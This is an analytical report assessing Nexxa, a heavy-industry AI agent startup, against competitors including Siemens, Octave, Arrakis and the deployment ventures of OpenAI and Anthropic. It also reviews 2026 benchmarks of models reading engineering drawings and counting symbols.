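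A customer would also depend more on Nexxa at each stage. By the third stage, Nexxa's platform would hold the rules, the logs and the connections to every other system, so a rival would struggle to replace it. Anyone buying Nitro to keep their old programs should settle at the start who owns those records and whether the project can stop after the second stage. Nexxa has not published its terms on either point.

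If the five to seven years begin with the first installation, a customer that signed in 2026 would finish between 2031 and 2033. Nexxa has existed only since 2024 and still has to raise its Series A, so such a customer also takes the risk that the company will fail before then.

### The infrastructure gap

Nexxa supports its argument with a $3.7 trillion gap in US infrastructure investment. The number is correct. It comes from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), a professional body that grades US infrastructure every four years. ASCE's *Investment Pays* (2025) gives the calculation for the ten years from 2024 to 2033:

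$9.1 trillion needed − $5.4 trillion expected = $3.7 trillion gap

The first figure is the cost of bringing 18 kinds of infrastructure, from roads and railways to schools and parks, into good repair. The second includes public and private money and is based on Congress keeping funding at recent levels. If funding fell back to its level before the recent increases, the gap would be $4.4 trillion.

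Nexxa also warns that the gap between what needs building and what the industry can deliver will keep widening unless industry becomes more productive. ASCE (2025) reports a higher headline figure than the $2.59 trillion in its previous report. But ASCE added broadband to the list in 2025, and its detailed study of 11 of the categories found a smaller gap than the study's 2020 edition did. Rail is a better example for Nexxa because it is one of only two categories whose grades fell.

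The bigger difficulty is that ASCE measured a shortage of money, while Nexxa sells a way to save engineers' time. Suppose engineering makes up a tenth of every project's cost and AI cuts that part by 30%. Total costs would fall by 3%, or about $270 billion of the $9.1 trillion, leaving a gap of more than $3.4 trillion. Faster planning could save more by shortening delays, but it would not speed up a project waiting for funds or a permit.

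Another figure in the article is probably a slip. Nexxa writes that about a third of the country's 220,000-plus bridges need rehabilitation or replacement. The US has more than 600,000 bridges, so 220,000 is most likely the number that need work.

### How much Nexxa could sell

Wehn described Nexxa's market to Pulse 2.0 as a "multi-trillion-dollar opportunity". In its report on the seed round, SiliconANGLE cited an estimate by Cognitive Market Research that heavy industry engineering was worth $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion in 2023 to 2024.

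Estimates of this kind measure the work that the whole industry sells. *Heavy And Civil Engineering Construction Market Outlook 2025-2034*, from a different research firm, puts the market at $1.8 trillion for 2025, counting projects such as highways, bridges, tunnels and water systems. Most of the price of a bridge covers inputs such as steel, concrete, machinery and labour, none of which Nexxa sells. If the price of steel doubled, the estimated market would grow without any increase in Nexxa's possible sales.

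A more useful estimate starts with the number of people who might use the software. Nexxa claimed in July 2025 that more than 4 million industrial engineers rely on fragmented in-house systems, according to Pulse 2.0. The $5,000 a year per engineer in this table is only an assumption.

| Share of the 4 million engineers | Engineers | Yearly sales at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000,000 | $20 billion |
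| 10% | 400,000 | $2 billion |
| 1% | 40,000 | $200 million |

Even the top row is only 1% of $2 trillion. Nexxa could charge more if its agents did work that customers now pay people to do. But if all 4 million engineers earned $100,000 a year, their combined pay would be $400 billion, a fifth of the $2 trillion, and no customer would pay an engineer's whole salary to save part of the engineer's time. Nexxa doesn't need a market of trillions to justify a $9 million investment, because sales of $200 million a year would make it a very successful startup.

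### Arrakis, a competitor with a similar view

Arrakis, a startup based in London and Paris, has different investors from Nexxa but reached much the same conclusions. It was seven months old when it announced $38 million in funding in July 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Arrakis, betting AI's biggest payoff is in industrial sectors not office work*, reported that its latest round, a $30 million Series A, valued the company at $140 million including the new money. It had five customers and about 15 employees.

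In its press release, Arrakis says industrial companies are held back by decades-old software, fragmented systems and manual work. Like Nexxa, Arrakis sends its own engineers to customers and puts agents into the systems those customers already have. The two companies have announced no investors in common. Arrakis's similar account makes it less likely that Nexxa's diagnosis is just one founder's sales pitch, but both companies profit if customers believe it.

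Arrakis has disclosed more than Nexxa about how it charges and which models it uses. About half of its fees usually depend on hitting a performance target, so it shares the cost if a project fails. Chief executive Rafael Quintanilla, formerly a vice president at Accel, told Kahn that Arrakis typically starts with models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It then moves customers to freely available models, such as the French company Mistral's, and adds its own software around them. Quintanilla claims this improves quality two to four times and cuts the cost of running the models by about 70%. It also lets customers avoid depending on a single AI supplier.

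Nexxa concentrates on drawings, estimates and other engineering tasks, whereas Arrakis's project for a shipping company listed in New York involved finance. Arrakis set out to give the company a daily view of cash flow instead of a monthly one. Its engineers rebuilt the spreadsheet that staff were using, had AI fill in the data, and designed the system to learn from the staff's corrections. Arrakis also depends less on the argument about mid-sized firms. Its customers include companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and Quintanilla said family-controlled businesses had been the most receptive.

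Quintanilla contrasted Arrakis with three kinds of competitor. One is Palantir, a US company whose software combines and analyses data for governments and large businesses. Quintanilla called it expensive and said its technology was "starting to become legacy", though about half of Arrakis's team came from Palantir. Palantir's customers don't seem to agree about the technology. Its revenue rose 96% to $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Revenue from US businesses rose 148%, according to a company headline on 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Quintanilla may still be right about the price, because Palantir can grow this fast without serving smaller firms.

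Prometheus, led by Jeff Bezos and the former Google executive Vik Bajaj, is building AI tools for designing and making physical products. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) reported in June that Prometheus was raising $12 billion. Bezos gave the example of increasing a jet engine's thrust by 10%, which can take ten years. Quintanilla said that Prometheus would work on the core engineering of an aircraft, while Arrakis wants to handle the operations around it. Nexxa is closer to engineering than Arrakis is, so Prometheus could become a more direct competitor to Nexxa. But Prometheus has acknowledged that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" to train on, which gives some advantage to companies whose engineers already work inside customers' systems.

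Consultancies such as Accenture and Boston Consulting Group are also moving into industrial AI. Quintanilla argued that they still often have an incentive to sell hours of human work, and that chief executives are tired of suppliers who won't commit to short deadlines. Arrakis and Nexxa also rely on people at customers' sites, so they could end up with similar costs. According to The Next Web's *Arrakis emerges from stealth with $38 million to bring AI to factories*, the central test for Arrakis is whether it can serve many more customers without its costs rising sharply.

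## The argument for buying agents from industrial software suppliers

The obvious alternative to Nexxa is the company whose software a customer already runs. A factory that uses Siemens controllers could buy agents from Siemens, and a firm that designs chemical plants in Octave's programs could buy them from Octave. These suppliers control their programs' data formats and how other software can access the data. They also have support contracts with their customers and, in many cases, decades of trust.

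### Access and trust

In a plant-design program, a pump is stored as a record with a number, a size, a material and links to the connected pipes. The supplier that wrote the program can let its own agent read that record directly. An outsider such as Nexxa may get only an exported drawing and have to work out the rest from its symbols and labels, which can introduce errors.

The supplier has a similar advantage when an agent needs to enter data. It can add an API to an old program or give its own agent functions that outsiders don't get. It can also test the agent on an update before customers install it. The supplier sets the terms on which others connect, so it could charge for access or ban automated use in its licence. Nexxa has not publicly complained of such treatment, but its business depends on suppliers letting its agents use their software.

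Some suppliers also own the software that can check an agent's work. *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* (Daws, 2026) reports that Siemens is developing agents that schedule factory production, and that digital twins (computer models of the factory) check the schedules before release. A startup would have to build such a model or persuade the customer to share one.

Controlling the format gives a supplier less of an advantage when the documents are old. Siemens has its own AI service for digitising old piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs), which show the pipes, valves and sensors in a plant. If the only copy of a diagram is a 30-year-old scan, Siemens has to recognise the symbols just as Nexxa would.

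Trust may matter more than access. Nieman of the technology group G42 said in an article on Siemens's website that customers in utilities, oil and gas, aerospace and government want two-year pilots or formal assessments of a supplier. A two-year pilot starting the day Nexxa announced its seed round would end in January 2028, about a year after the company hopes to raise its Series A. Established suppliers have often already passed such assessments.

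Siemens is also less likely to go bankrupt than Nexxa. It had revenue of €78.9 billion in the year to September 2025, so it takes in the equivalent of Nexxa's total funding in less than two hours. A large company can still discontinue a product that sells badly, but Siemens's size makes it the safer choice for projects that last as long as the ones Nexxa proposes.

### Siemens's agents and marketplace

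At a Detroit trade fair in May 2025, Siemens announced a move to agents. It already sold "copilots", assistants that answer questions and draft work inside its programs. Siemens (2025) described agents that carry out entire processes and an orchestrator that chooses which ones to use for each task, much as Nitro does. Users still see the copilot, while the agents work behind it.

One of the copilots Siemens listed writes code for industrial controllers from plain-language instructions, and another helps engineers use NX, Siemens's design program. A third helps maintenance teams diagnose equipment, and in pilots it cut the time spent on reactive maintenance by an average of 25%. None of the listed copilots prices a job from drawings, so Trimble's symbol-counting tools compete more closely with Nexxa's estimating work.

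Siemens also said agents could raise its customers' productivity by up to 50%, but it gave no measurement to support the number. Rainer Brehm, who runs the factory automation business, said the company "envisioned" such increases.

The more unusual part of Siemens's plan was a hub for industrial agents on the Siemens Xcelerator Marketplace, where it offers its own and its partners' products. Customers could get other companies' agents there, and Siemens said its own agents would work with them. This weakens a common objection to large suppliers, that choosing one means accepting whatever it makes. Siemens could bring a startup customers it would struggle to reach alone, but Siemens would also decide who gets listed and could see which agents sell well before building its own.

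### Intelligence Center X

On 1 June 2026 Siemens launched Intelligence Center X, software for building agents and applications that draw on data from across a business. The company assembled it largely from existing products (Siemens, 2026). Its components include Mendix, a low-code platform on which people build applications mainly by arranging ready-made parts; Graph Studio, which links records held in different systems; and AI Studio, which provides tools for building AI models.

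The product connects data from engineering, manufacturing, the supply chain and service. Suppose a customer complains about a scratched sheet of glass. The order is in one system, the production record in another, and the readings from the machine that cut the sheet in a third. A graph that links all three lets an agent trace the sheet back to the machine without an employee searching each system. Nexxa's "intelligence graph" probably has a similar purpose.

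Siemens provides policy controls that limit what its agents may do and records that let customers trace and audit the agents' actions. It also describes processes in which people work alongside the agents and stay involved in decisions. The launch announcement does not specify which actions need a person's approval, so a buyer would have to ask. Siemens's emphasis has changed since 2025, when it promoted agents that execute processes "without human intervention", although users could choose which tasks to delegate. Verdantix's *Siemens Realize LIVE Europe 2026* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Siemens was presenting agents that run whole processes under human supervision.

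Siemens, citing Verdantix, says 74% of AI pilots fail to reach production. It blames fragmented data, inconsistent governance and weak links between AI and daily work. IT Brief UK's *Siemens launches AI software to scale industrial use* (2026) observed that Siemens is betting these problems matter more than the choice of model. De Rycker of Accel gave a similar diagnosis, which supports Siemens's case as well as Nexxa's.

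### The results at Vivix and Axiz

Siemens supported the launch with results from two customers, the Brazilian flat-glass maker Vivix Vidros Planos and the IT distributor Axiz. All the figures come from Siemens's announcement, some in quotations from the customers' managers.

| Customer | Reported result | What produced it, according to Siemens or the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Vivix | 85% less time to resolve production issues | Nearly 30 Mendix applications |
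| Vivix | 6,000 hours of manual work saved in one year | Nearly 30 Mendix applications |
| Vivix | Customer complaints resolved in under one day, down from five | Nearly 30 Mendix applications |
| Axiz | 95% less manual effort in a pricing process | Intelligence Center X |
| Axiz | 100% accuracy in data ingestion | Intelligence Center X |

The Vivix results are good evidence that connecting a factory's data is useful, but much weaker evidence for agents. They are specific and come from a working factory, but Siemens credits them to a set of applications, and ordinary software can save a lot of time by putting scattered data on one screen. The 6,000 hours also cover a full year, so Vivix was probably using many of the applications well before Siemens launched Intelligence Center X.

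The saving in labour is also modest. At 2,000 working hours a year, 6,000 hours is the work of three full-time employees, or about 200 hours for each application. Faster repairs, which Siemens did not put a value on, may well be worth more to Vivix than the hours saved, because a glass line producing faulty sheets loses money until someone finds the cause.

Vivix has also built an AI "Virtual Engineer" on Intelligence Center X. It runs on Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Anthropic also sells Claude to Siemens's competitors, so Siemens's advantage here comes from the data and connections around the model.

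The Axiz example is closer to what Nexxa sells, because pricing products resembles preparing a quote, but its results are harder to interpret. A 95% reduction could mean thousands of hours or a few dozen, and accurate data ingestion means only that the system imported the data correctly, not that it set the right price.

### Siemens's relations with Nexxa

Wehn used to work at Siemens, which Nexxa names as a customer. Siemens lists Nexxa among the partners in its Xcelerator programme, but since June 2026 it has also sold a product that competes with Nitro.

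Siemens's comments on Nexxa are favourable but limited. Mario Mattern, who was responsible for partnerships and startups at Siemens Mobility, the group's rail business, said that Nexxa "demonstrates strong potential" and praised its ability to connect with existing software. He called this ability highly relevant to Siemens's customers and partners, and gave it as the reason for including Nexxa in the programme. Nexxa published the statement in its July 2025 press release, *Nexxa.ai Raises $4.4M to Bring Specialized AI to Heavy Industries*.

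Mattern did not say that Siemens used Nexxa's agents or had measured their results. Siemens's partner page classifies Nexxa as a service provider that helps customers install, connect, operate or maintain Siemens Xcelerator products, and doesn't describe Siemens as a customer. The page lists nine industries, including transportation, construction and power utilities, and its description of the agents reads like Nexxa's own marketing. The claim that Siemens is a customer therefore rests on Nexxa's word. It may well be true, since large companies often buy from startups without announcing it.

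Siemens can be both a partner and a competitor to Nexxa because different divisions are involved. Mattern spoke for the rail business, while Intelligence Center X comes from Siemens Digital Industries Software. A rail manager with an urgent problem might prefer Nexxa even if another division sells something similar. The partnership is still riskier for Nexxa than for Siemens, which would lose only one small partner if it ended the arrangement. Nexxa would lose one of the only two customers it has named and a route to many others.

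### Octave's work with Fluor and MAIRE

The supplier's advantage is easier to see in engineering design, where a mistake on one document can affect hundreds of others. Octave makes software for designing, building and operating large facilities such as refineries. It was part of the Swedish technology group Hexagon until 2026. Security On Screen's *Octave Intelligence plc listed on Nasdaq New York* reported that Hexagon's shareholders voted at that year's annual meeting to distribute all of Octave's shares.

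Two large engineering contractors, Fluor of the United States and MAIRE of Italy, are developing AI tools with Octave. The tools are meant to automate planning, check P&IDs for compliance, and review 3D design models, according to *Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners* (Chakraborty, 2026). The article, published on 23 November, describes work in progress, so it is too early to judge the results.

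A plant's P&ID might show a 6-inch pipe leaving a pump while its 3D model shows a 4-inch one. Each document looks correct on its own, so if nobody compares them, the error may not surface until workers try to fit the pipe. Octave's *The business value of AI in detail design* gives similar examples, such as equipment labels that don't match between systems. Octave argues that its connected engineering data lets AI run these checks earlier and more often than people can. The company already sells software for validating P&IDs and a browser-based program for reviewing 2D and 3D designs, so an agent could work in the software where engineers already record their comments.

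Octave estimates that design-related rework costs a low single-digit percentage of a project's total. At 2%, rework on a $1 billion plant would cost $20 million. Octave also cites a project that saved more than $2.5 million through clash detection, which finds places where two objects occupy the same space, such as a pipe that runs through a beam. The example shows the value of checking designs early, but conventional software has done clash detection for years, so the savings are weak evidence of what an AI agent would add.

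Octave also sends its own people to work with customers, as Nexxa does. In July, Octave (2026) launched CoLabs, a programme in which its product and technical staff work with a customer's employees for 11 weeks to build an AI tool around the customer's real data. Fluor and the contractor Bechtel were among the first participants. On 18 November, Octave (2026) reported that early CoLabs projects had cut manual effort by "up to" 60%. That is the best result, and the average could be much lower. Even a project that started on launch day would have ended on 30 September, leaving little time to see whether the savings lasted.

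When MAIRE and Octave announced their AI partnership in September, Octave (2026) said the two had worked together for 20 years. Nexxa cannot match that history. It could try to win work from the same contractors in programs Octave doesn't make, but Octave is expanding too. In November, Octave (2026) announced it was buying Cerebre, whose technology will add live information from operating plants to Octave's engineering records.

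### Customers with software from many suppliers

Nexxa would probably reply that few customers do all their work in one supplier's software. A rail contractor might draw in AutoCAD, keep its accounts in SAP, plan its crews in Excel and price jobs in a program that an employee wrote years ago. Siemens makes none of these, so an agent that works perfectly in Siemens's own programs would be little help to this contractor. Nexxa has no such software of its own to favour and promises to connect whatever the customer already uses.

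This reply is unconvincing because startups aren't the only companies whose agents can work across suppliers. Siemens offers Intelligence Center X as a standalone platform for companies whose factory systems come from other suppliers, and says it runs on top of what a customer already owns. Vivix's applications connect Siemens's Industrial Edge to SAP's business software and to Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing data.

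But SAP and Snowflake are widely used products with well-documented APIs. The contractor's 2004 pricing program probably has none, and Siemens does not mention operating such programs through the screen in its announcements of its agents and Intelligence Center X. Siemens could instead help the contractor build a new pricing application in Mendix. That might be the better long-term solution, but it would mean replacing the old program, which Nexxa's customers are paying to avoid.

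Siemens also loses much of its advantage outside its own software. Autodesk, which makes AutoCAD, has no obvious reason to give Siemens better access than it gives Nexxa. Both companies are outsiders when their agents work in a competitor's program or one the customer built. Siemens still has more money and a longer record, but Nexxa, if its account of its work is accurate, has more experience with programs that have no API.

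The choice therefore depends largely on which software a customer works in. A factory that runs mostly on Siemens and SAP has good reason to try Siemens first, and a contractor that designs in Octave's programs has good reason to try Octave. Nexxa has a better case with a company whose most important program is old, built in-house and closed to other software. Such a company should ask to see an agent complete a real job in that program before signing with any supplier.

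## The argument for general models installed by AI laboratories

A company whose main program is old and closed could also hire the maker of the AI model. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a business that sends engineers to customers to build agents around its models. If those models can read a drawing and operate an old program without much help, the customer may not need a specialist like Nexxa.

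### How better models could replace a specialist

General models have already replaced some of the technology that suppliers used to build at their own expense. A multimodal model can do much of what a specially trained symbol detector does, and agents that read the screen are replacing RPA.

The case against Nexxa assumes that general models will keep improving quickly. A laboratory spreads the cost of its models over millions of users, while Nexxa has to recover the cost of its own vision models from a few industrial customers. As general models improve, the remaining work is mostly connecting them to a customer's data and learning the customer's rules, which the laboratory's engineers can also do.

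The laboratories also see new models first. OpenAI (2026) calls this "a major advantage" because its engineers can design systems for abilities its models don't have yet. Suppose today's model misreads one schedule in five, and the laboratory is testing one that misreads one in fifty. Nexxa might spend three months building checks to catch mistakes that will soon be rare, while the laboratory's engineers would know to skip that work. The State of AI, a website on business uses of AI, reported that Anthropic is giving its own venture similar visibility into its plans.

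There is some evidence that a general model can handle industrial material. Forrester's *What Anthropic's Two Recent Announcements Mean For Manufacturers* reports that IFS, an industrial software supplier, used Claude to build Resolve, which looks for early signs of equipment failure in sensor readings, logs and schematics. Anthropic's *IFS Nexus Black builds industrial AI with Claude* says that the laboratory's open standard for connecting AI to other programs also makes legacy systems easier to reach. But IFS is itself a specialist with decades of industrial data, so Resolve shows that a specialist can do without its own model, not that a customer can do without the specialist.

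The weakest premise is that better models reduce the need for custom work, and the laboratories' own staff give reasons to doubt it. Anthropic's Garvan Doyle said in Business Wire's *The AI Native Enterprise Services Firm Backed by Anthropic* that bringing AI into a business "takes more than a great model". Recall, which summarises podcasts, reports a similar view from Anthropic's venture, that better models help but most of a project's time goes into other things. The laboratories are also recruiting hundreds of engineers, which suggests that their models still need people to install them.

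The argument still holds in a narrower form. Better models may replace much of a specialist company's technology without replacing its engineers, but a laboratory can hire engineers too. A laboratory's early access to its own models matters less, because the advantage ends when it releases the model and Nexxa can use it. A lead of a few months could win a contract but would make little difference over a project of five to seven years, unless laboratories began holding models back for much longer.

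### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI launched the Deployment Company on 11 May with more than $4 billion in initial investment. The private equity firm TPG leads its 19 partners, which are investment firms, consultancies and companies that install business software. OpenAI kept majority ownership and control. The deal valued the new company at $10 billion before the investment and guaranteed investors a minimum return of 17.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026).

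The company got its first engineers by agreeing to buy Tomoro, an AI consulting firm that had worked for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. Tomoro was to bring about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that the deal would give the company "hundreds" of forward-deployed engineers in total. OpenAI did not disclose the price.

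A typical project starts with a study of where AI would be most valuable to the customer. The engineers and the customer's managers then choose a few tasks, and the engineers build, test and install a system that connects OpenAI's models to the customer's data and tools. Nexxa's installations follow much the same steps.

Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese article based on a Wall Street Journal report, says the Deployment Company was still choosing its first customers after the Northslope deal and planned to favour companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time. It also gives the clearest result so far from OpenAI's engineers, at the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank's staff had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer proposed a new design in which some agents check the work of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA is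 also a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has an interest in the venture's success.

OpenAI's industrial examples are much vaguer. OpenAI offers the Deployment Company's engineers alongside Frontier, its platform for running agents in large organisations. Its Frontier page describes an unnamed manufacturer that used simulations to plan more than $1 billion of capital spending, and an unnamed energy customer that predicts the effects of natural disasters. Neither example involves pricing a job from drawings or working in an old engineering program.

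### Anthropic's Ode

Anthropic had announced its own services firm a week earlier, on 4 May, with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) said the firm would work with mid-sized companies. It gave community banks, regional health systems and mid-sized manufacturers as examples of companies that could gain from AI but lack the staff to install it. Consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte would continue to lead this work for the largest companies.

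The firm had no name until 15 July, when Hellman & Friedman (2026) and its partners introduced it as Ode with Anthropic. It grew out of Fractional AI, a services startup that the venture bought in May and whose founders now run Ode. In August, Ode bought Casper Studios to better connect Claude to customers' existing systems (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*). By then it had about 160 senior engineers, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter citing the Wall Street Journal.

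Ode seems to have moved faster than the Deployment Company. By November it was working with several dozen companies, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an article in The Information. About half belonged to Ode's investors. Its customers included the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman and LogicGate, which sells risk and compliance software. Ode built LogicGate an agent that cut the time to set up a new client from 120 days to 90 or fewer.

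Hellman & Friedman says Ode's team has experience in manufacturing but does not name a manufacturer. A few web searches in early December 2026 found no industrial customer named by either venture. Some customers may have asked for confidentiality, as most of Nexxa's have.

### Competition for mid-sized manufacturers

Nexxa argued in February that large suppliers neglect mid-sized industrial firms. Three months later, Anthropic announced a firm to serve mid-sized companies. Nexxa may have been right then, but it can no longer assume that large AI companies will ignore its customers.

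| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode | Nexxa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised or committed | More than $4 billion | About $1.5 billion | $14 million |
| Staff | "Hundreds" of forward-deployed engineers | About 160 senior engineers | 26 employees |
| Customers identified publicly | None found; BBVA worked with OpenAI's engineers | LogicGate, Citrin Cooperman | Siemens, Matikon |

Ode's investors may matter more for their access to customers than for their money. A private equity firm that owns a pump manufacturer can introduce Ode to the manufacturer's chief executive and press for a trial. Forrester expects Ode to begin with companies its investors own, many of them industrial. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Nexxa usually has to find such customers one at a time and persuade them to trust a startup.

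A shortage of engineers protects Nexxa for now. The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* describes private equity firms and laboratories still working out how to hire enough of them. OpenAI usually sends one to five engineers to a customer. If Ode put five on every project, its 160 engineers could handle 32 projects at once, which would leave most mid-sized manufacturers without help.

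The shortage of engineers may not last. Anthropic plans to spend $100 million training 10,000 deployment engineers at its customers and partners by the end of 2027, Le Fil IA reported. Some manufacturers could then install Claude with their own staff. In the meantime, Nexxa has to compete with two much richer employers for engineers.

### Knowledge of the trade

The most obvious reply Nexxa, which calls its product "specialized AI", could make is that a general supplier doesn't understand the work. For example, a rail estimator knows that crews may be able to work beside a busy line for only a few hours each night. An estimate that ignores this will be far too low even if the agent counts every part correctly.

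A general model's training data may well cover night work, since manuals and textbooks do. It will not include how much a particular contractor adds to the price for night work, but Nexxa won't know that either until the contractor explains it. Anthropic expects its venture to learn such things from customers' employees. In its example of a group of medical practices, engineers work with clinicians and build tools around what the clinicians know. The BBVA project seems to have worked this way too, with the bank's staff supplying knowledge of credit and OpenAI's engineer supplying knowledge of agents.

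The specialist's main advantage is therefore its experience with earlier customers. After several installations, Nexxa's engineers should know which estimating programs accept a wrong quantity without warning and which symbols agents often confuse. An engineer from Ode might have to learn this through mistakes on a customer's job. The advantage is plausible, but Nexxa has published nothing that measures it, and no public test compares its agents with a laboratory's installation on the same job. The laboratories have no named industrial customers, which helps Nexxa's case a little, but both ventures are less than a year old.

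### Freedom to switch models

A specialist can use whichever model works best, while a laboratory has an obvious reason to install its own. Good evidence supports this reply. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026), Fractional AI was to end its 11-month partnership with OpenAI when it joined Anthropic's venture. According to Recall's summary, Ode will consider other companies' models but chooses Claude whenever it works well enough. A customer that needs a model to read drawings might therefore not get the best one available.

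The value of the freedom to switch models depends on how much the models differ. Axios observed in its report on Northslope that leading models are becoming more comparable. If so, a customer loses little accuracy by staying with one laboratory, but also has less reason to hire that laboratory for its model. The freedom to switch would then be useful mainly for bargaining over price.

The evidence shows a limit on the laboratories, but it doesn't show that Nexxa's customers avoid that limit, because Nexxa has not said whether they can change models. Arrakis moves customers between models, so it is a better example of the benefit of being able to change them.

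Customers can also become dependent on the software around the model, and Ode's terms on this look better than any Nexxa has published. Most Ode customers keep the software it builds and may continue to use or resell it without paying royalties, according to Le Fil IA. LogicGate already sells its agent to other companies. Anthropic's own engineering team, which is separate from Ode, prefers to keep what it builds and license it to the customer, and some companies have refused.

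### Running costs and the first contract

Specialists also say they can run agents more cheaply. A laboratory earns money when customers use its models, so it has less reason than an independent supplier to move routine work to a cheap, freely available model. But Arrakis's 70% saving is one company's figure for its own service, and Nexxa has published no running costs.

The argument about small first contracts has firmer support, at least on the laboratories' side. Le Fil IA reported that LogicGate's project cost a fixed fee of a few million dollars, which is well below the $10 million contracts Nexxa complains about but still a lot for a mid-sized manufacturer. A parts supplier with yearly sales of $50 million would spend 6% of its revenue on a $3 million project before knowing whether the agent worked.

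Nexxa promises a small first contract but has published no price, so a buyer cannot tell how small. The price of one Ode project doesn't establish Ode's minimum either, since Ode may accept cheaper projects.

Customers also don't need an industrial specialist to start small. Hyde, a startup backed by Bain Capital Ventures and General Catalyst, sends two engineers for about four weeks and charges a recurring fee for its platform. Le Fil IA reported that nearly half of Hyde's contracted revenue depends on results, such as targets for car sales. If Ode or the Deployment Company copied that offer, Nexxa would lose one of its clearest advantages with smaller manufacturers.

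## Whether the agents are accurate enough, and who checks their work

Web searches in early December 2026 found no independent test of Nexxa's agents, and Nexxa has published no error rates. Some other suppliers publish test results. octonomy (2026), which sells agents for technical support, announced in June that its platform had reached 96% accuracy on questions about manufacturing documents and schematics. The Tolly Group, which evaluates business technology, ran the test.

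The best evidence about Nexxa's kind of work therefore comes from tests of other systems. Across several published in 2026, the leading models generally read drawings much better than they operated the programs engineers use.

### Takeoffs from house plans

The test closest to Nexxa's estimating work comes from Handoff, a company that sells takeoff software. *Handoff-H1* (Chicelli, Alves and colleagues, 2026) compared Handoff's own system with seven general models and with professional estimators. All worked from the same ten sets of house drawings and listed the materials for nine trades, such as framing, plumbing and electrical work. The researchers scored 1,348 materials against a reference takeoff that at least two estimators and two construction experts had accepted.

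The score combines two measures. Coverage is the share of the required materials that appear in the takeoff, and precision is the share of those whose quantity is within 25% of the reference:

score = coverage^0.4 × precision^0.6

| | Score | Coverage | Precision | Found, with quantity within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff-H1 | 81.6 | 86.1% | 78.8% | about 68% |
| Professional estimators | 77.6 | 65.5% | 87.9% | about 58% |
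| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 61.4 | 77.3% | 52.8% | about 41% |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 58.6 | 72.3% | 51.3% | about 37% |

The last column multiplies coverage by precision. Even the best system missed about a third of the materials or got their quantities badly wrong. The estimators did worse because, although they measured well, they left a lot out, especially beams, joists and items that appear only in small details. The general models found most of the materials but measured only about half of those acceptably.

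In electrical work, the trade nearest to Nexxa's lighting product, the estimators scored 85, Handoff's system 81 and the best general model 72. Handoff's biggest lead over the estimators was in drywall, where it scored 85 to their 61. Drywall quantities have to be worked out from wall areas and specifications on several sheets.

These results support Nexxa's case for specialised software, but Handoff had an obvious interest in them. It built the test, and its own staff helped decide the correct answers. An AI model did the scoring. The test covered ten houses, which is weak evidence of how such software would perform on a train depot. The 25% tolerance is also loose for a supplier. If a job needs 48 light fittings, a takeoff that lists 58 counts as correct.

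### Counting symbols and reading diagrams

AI models were clearly weak at counting at the start of the year. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on counting doors, windows and rooms on 120 floor plans. The models often got the exact number of doors or windows on only 40% to 55% of the plans. On separate questions about printed text, the best accuracy was 95%.

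By November the results were only somewhat better. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (Li, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested newer models on 1,574 counting questions about floor plans, circuit diagrams, mechanical drawings and molecular diagrams. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the exact number 59.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 54.1% and Claude Opus 5 51.9%. On one collection of floor plans, none of the three got more than 26% right.

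Those scores may understate what the models can do, because the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and Claude Opus 5 without extended reasoning. Many of the misses were also small, with GPT-5.6 Sol off by an average of 1.4 objects per question. But Li and colleagues also found that a correct total can hide mistakes. A model may miss one door and count an unrelated symbol in its place, which an engineer who checks only the total would not notice.

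GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, reads drawings much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about real bridge and tunnel drawings. Each question had six options, one to four of them correct, and a model had to choose exactly the right ones. On questions about a single sheet, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2% and GPT-6 Astra 93.3%. On questions about which objects a count should include, they scored 62.8% and 87.0%. Counting has therefore probably improved too, although answering these questions is not the same as counting every fitting on a plan. The drawings were clean prints, so the scores may not carry over to the scans that many older companies keep.

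GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it had to change a drawing. In 19 tasks, Zheng and colleagues gave each model an existing sheet and new dimensions, and GPT-6 Astra got only 48% of the changed values right. In one task, the length of a steel bar in a bridge support increased from 3,430 to 5,042 millimetres, which affected other bars and the totals. The model gave one of those bars a length of 7,902 millimetres instead of 8,712 and left another unchanged, so every total was wrong.

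Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about computer-aided design (CAD) in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*. They found GPT-6 Astra useful at most stages, but it kept making errors in how dimensions depend on one another and how parts fit together. These errors matter when an agent revises an estimate after the contractor changes the drawing, but mostly not when it prices a finished drawing.

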